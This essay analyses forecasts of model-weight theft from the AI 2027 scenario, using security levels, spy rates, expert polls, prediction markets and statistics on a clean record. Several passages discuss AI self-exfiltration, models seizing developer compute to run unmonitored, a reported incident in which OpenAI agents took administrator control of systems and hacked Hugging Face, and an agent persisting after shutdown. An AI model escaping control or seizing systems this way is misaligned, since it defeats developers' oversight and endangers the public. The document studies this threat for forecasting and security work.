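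A second scale covers research secrets. To meet its standard, a developer must keep an attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the most useful 10 kilobytes of secrets from the past month. A kilobyte is a paragraph or two, and Dean thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get that much.

| OpenBrain | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
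| Weights security level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Staff with access to recent secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Staff leaking those secrets to the other side | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that its best AI can copy itself out | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

Dean put the leading American start-ups at level 2 until 2026, mainly because about 1,000 employees could work with the weights every day, and thought Google might already be at level 3. In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, when OpenBrain is at level 3. The theft is consistent with level 3, which is not assured to stop a state. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company reach level 5 by the end of the year.

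The supplement gives no probability for this theft, and a forecaster can write a scenario around an event that has a 30% chance of happening. But AI 2027 seems to treat the theft as likely. It describes a role-playing exercise that begins in April 2027 with the weights already stolen, and calls this the last point in the scenario that is close to "a robust prediction".

Some of the forecast can already be checked. Dean expected companies to reach SL3 by December 2026. Outside reviews reported that month rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so the forecast was about right or slightly too optimistic. Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but in September American agencies were still accusing six separate Chinese firms of distillation. The merger matters because the thief in the scenario is a state that backs a single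 project.

The authors have since revised their dates for AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Its written assessment doesn't grade the security levels. If the theft slipped at the same rate, it would move from early 2027 to around the beginning of 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved back towards earlier dates, with Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers going from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly again. The AI Futures Project published about a dozen posts between December 2025 and October 2026, but presented none of them as a new security forecast.

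### What the definitions imply

If a developer has a 95% chance of stopping each two-month attempt, and a state makes six attempts in a row over a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, assuming the attempts are independent. Over three years it is 60%. A developer could therefore meet the definition of level 5 and still lose its model to a state that kept trying. Real attempts share weaknesses, which lowers these figures, but several groups can also attack at the same time, which raises them.

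Dean's two-month limit presumably covers only the time needed to copy the file out once the thief has reached it, since RAND's state attackers may spend a year or more on an operation. A developer whose network limits stretch the copying to three months would then meet the definition even if the thief eventually succeeded. For April 2027, the forecast assumes a 10-terabyte model, stored at 8 bits per weight, and a thief who needs to move 5 terabytes a month. At that rate, a thief who compressed the file to an eighth of its size, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, would finish in about a week. Some of the supplement's rates don't fit its own definition. For December 2025, it assumes a 4-terabyte model and a rate of 1 terabyte a month, so copying would take four months.

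Dean assumes that 0.5% of staff are compromised at first, meaning they are spies or are acting under coercion, and that this share peaks at 1%. A group of 200 has a 63% chance of containing at least one compromised person at 0.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), and an 87% chance at 1%. These people leak research secrets, and many of them may have no way to copy the weights, so these figures are not the chance of a stolen model.

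Dean bases the 0.5% on the share of spies among the 1,000 or so most important staff of the Manhattan Project. That is a sensible precedent, but the true share may have been higher, because the count includes only spies who were eventually identified. On the other hand, the Soviet Union may have found recruitment easier than China does today, because it was a wartime ally and many scientists sympathised with it. In Nevo's example, each employee is 98% reliable, which gives a rate of 2%, four times Dean's.

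The estimates for self-exfiltration have less evidence behind them. Dean starts from a poll about how good at hacking an AI would have to be, then adjusts for the defences in place. For the Chinese developer in December 2027, the AI's skill alone implied a 50% chance of success, which Dean cut to 10% because the developer's defences had reached level 5 by then. The supplement does not specify whether such figures apply to one attempt or to a whole period. If 4% is the chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 34%.

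Dean's table also gives a 1% chance that, in December 2026, the AI could take over enough of its developer's computers to run unmonitored work, and that humans could regain control only by shutting the machines down. In July 2026, OpenAI's models gained administrator control over part of the company's research systems. OpenAI regained control, so the incident probably doesn't meet that definition, but it makes 1% look low. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at least three of the flaws the models used were previously unknown, and argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already shown that such an attack was possible.

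### The polls behind the forecast

Dean drew on two anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops run by FAR.Labs, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. In November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal leading AI weights from a US company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No company will reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
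| With a budget of over $100 billion, the government could bring a whole leading AI project to SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The 78% in the first row is the share of participants who thought a theft more likely than not, which is different from a 78% chance of theft. The share would be the same if each of those 21 participants had put the chance at 55%. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also more likely than most to think that security is inadequate.

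The second poll, in January 2025, had only ten participants but asked for numbers. On average, they gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had selected them to avoid this. For a Chinese project, the figure was 32%. These answers imply that about 0.36% and 0.19% of researchers are compromised. Those rates are close to Dean's 0.5%, but they don't independently support it, because Dean used the poll to set the numbers.

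The same ten people gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn within a month that a state had stolen a model in 2027, and a 42% chance that a computing cluster the size of OpenAI's Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised both because he thought AI progress and government involvement come faster in the scenario than the participants had assumed. The published timeline is therefore more optimistic about defence than the experts' forecasts, at least on these two points.

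### Markets and forecasting sites

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. In May 2026, one of its markets gave a 41% chance that one of four leading developers would announce a theft of weights by cyberattack before 2027. Two traders, both apparently automated, argued that this was much too high. One estimated 18%, pointing out that the developers had been complaining about distillation, which doesn't count. The other estimated about 25% because an attacker would have to break in and take the weights, not just code or documents, and the company would then have to admit it. That trader also bet against 2026 partly because AI 2027 puts such a theft in early 2027, so its estimate isn't independent of AI 2027's forecast.

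One of these traders moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6% by betting 78 units of play money. Because such a small bet could move the price that far, the price is weak evidence of what informed people believe.

No leading developer had announced such a theft by early December. A forecaster who accepted the 41% forecast in May and spread the risk evenly over the remaining months should now put the probability at about 6%.

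Even a reliable price would not give the chance of theft, because the market pays out only if a theft happens and the company notices and announces it before the year ends. Different combinations of these three probabilities could produce the same price. The next table shows the chance that at least one of the four companies would suffer a theft in those seven months, assuming thefts occur at random and the given share is announced in time.

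| Share of thefts announced in time | Chance of a theft if the price is 41% | Chance of a theft if the price is 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 18% |
| 50% | 65% | 33% |
| 30% | 83% | 48% |
| 10% | 99% | 86% |

Anyone who accepts the market's 41% and thinks companies hide most thefts must also believe that a theft was almost certain. Probably few of the traders believed that. A fall in the price is also ambiguous, because it could mean that traders expect better security or more secrecy.

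Other sites have comparable questions. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier*… covers any theft or leak from a frontier laboratory before 2030. In December 2024, the median forecast from six people was 65%. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, which also covers the period before 2030, stood at 50% in December 2025, but very little money had been bet on it. Spreading each forecast evenly over its period makes them easier to compare.

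| Event | Forecast | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| One of four named companies announces a theft by cyberattack | 41% over 7 months | 60% |
| Any frontier laboratory's weights are stolen or leaked | 65% over 5 years | 19% |
| A government or other authority names Russians as the thieves | 50% over 4 years | 16% |

The first event is much narrower than the second, but forecasters gave it three times the yearly chance. AI became far better at hacking between December 2024 and May 2026, which could explain part of the difference. The third event is narrower still, because Russia has to succeed and someone credible has to identify it as the thief. Taken together, the second and third forecasts would imply that Russia is responsible for most thefts and that investigators are very good at catching it. More likely, too few people were forecasting to correct the mistakes.

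In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance to *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*…, which asks whether the AI agents in the Hugging Face intrusion took any OpenAI weights. This question also combines an event with its confirmation, so until someone demonstrates that no copy got out, a low forecast could reflect either a small chance of theft or a small chance of anyone confirming it. The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should have to demonstrate this, although its author doesn't think it very likely that a copy got out.

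State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes an AI-led cyberattack that steals the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory, and an agent that copies itself out and keeps running after its original is shut down. It gives no probabilities. The report counts 33 of its 69 graded predictions since 2018 as correct, but only two of the latest ten, and the predictions are chosen partly for their boldness. A theft that stays secret would also count as a miss.

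### What a clean record can show

Suppose that four leading developers have each gone four years without a known theft of their weights, a total of 16 developer-years. If each had a chance *q* of a theft every year, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *q*)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when *q* is 17%, which is therefore the usual 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20, so the record rules it out by this standard. The bound doesn't show which lower rate is right, and rates of 1% and 5% a year both fit the record well.

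This calculation assumes that every theft becomes known. If only a share *d* of them do, and each developer suffers λ thefts a year on average, the chance of a clean record is e^(−16*d*λ). Setting that to 5% gives

λ = 3 / (16*d*)

where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. With *d* at 30%, λ is about 0.62 thefts a year, so the chance of at least one theft in a year could be as high as 46%.

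The last column of the next table shows how many times more likely the clean record is if a developer's yearly chance of theft is 3% than if it is 20%.

| Share of thefts that become known | Upper bound on the yearly chance | How strongly the record favours 3% over 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 22 to 1 |
| 50% | 31% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 30% | 46% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 85% | 1.4 to 1 |

If every theft were reported, the record would settle the argument between these two views for most people, but if only one in ten becomes known, it should hardly change anyone's mind. Nobody has measured *d*. The closest figure is the second workshop's 47%, which covers only whether the US government finds out within a month, and the government might not tell the public.

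The other assumptions also tend to make the record look more informative than it is. The calculation gives 2023 the same weight as 2026, although models are now worth more to a thief and attackers have better tools. If only the last two years are relevant, the bound with full reporting rises from 17% to 31%. The calculation also treats the four companies as independent. If they were so similar that each year counted as a single observation, there would be four observations instead of 16, and the bound would be 53%. News of a theft can also take years to come out, so a lack of reported thefts in 2026 is weaker evidence today than it will be in 2029.

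Whether the record is clean depends on what counts as an event. Meta, one of the four companies in the Manifold market, had its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023. Counting that leak raises the upper bound, assuming full reporting, from 17% to 26%, and gives a simple estimate of one in 16, or about 6% a year.

For forecasts of announcements, however, under-reporting doesn't weaken the record, because unannounced thefts don't count. The Manifold price of 41% implied about 0.23 announced thefts per developer per year. At that rate, 16 developer-years would pass without an announcement only about 3% of the time. At the rate implied by the trader's 18%, that would happen 26% of the time. The record therefore supports the traders who bet against the market, unless the danger had risen sharply by the spring of 2026.

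### What would count for or against each forecast

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If the Manifold market resolves NO, a forecaster who gave YES a 41% chance was not necessarily mistaken, because events with that probability should fail to happen 59% of the time.

| Forecast | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers reach level 3 by the end of 2026 | A long run of failed test thefts by skilled teams and trusted staff | An employee or test team that easily copies the weights |
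| China steals a leading model in early 2027 | An indictment, or a Chinese model that responds to the developer's secret phrase | A forensic search that finds no unexplained transfers |
| 0.5–1% of staff are compromised | Several prosecutions at one company | Thorough vetting of a large staff that finds nobody |
| AI has under a 1% chance of copying itself out before 2027 | Realistic tests in which models try and fail | Proof that the July 2026 agents took weights |
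| A 65% chance of a theft or leak before 2030 | Any confirmed case at a frontier laboratory | Several more clean years with good detection |

Even a large vetting exercise can miss every spy. Suppose a company vets 1,000 people with a method that catches half of all spies. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the vetting would still find nobody about 8% of the time.

The absence of a reported theft by mid-2027 would be weak evidence against the theft in AI 2027, because the developer in that scenario has strong reasons not to disclose it. If outside investigators could examine developers' records and find 90% of past thefts instead of 30%, the same 16 developer-years without a detected theft would lower the upper bound from 46% to 19%. With detection still at 30%, four developers would need 12 years without a detected theft to reach the 19% bound.
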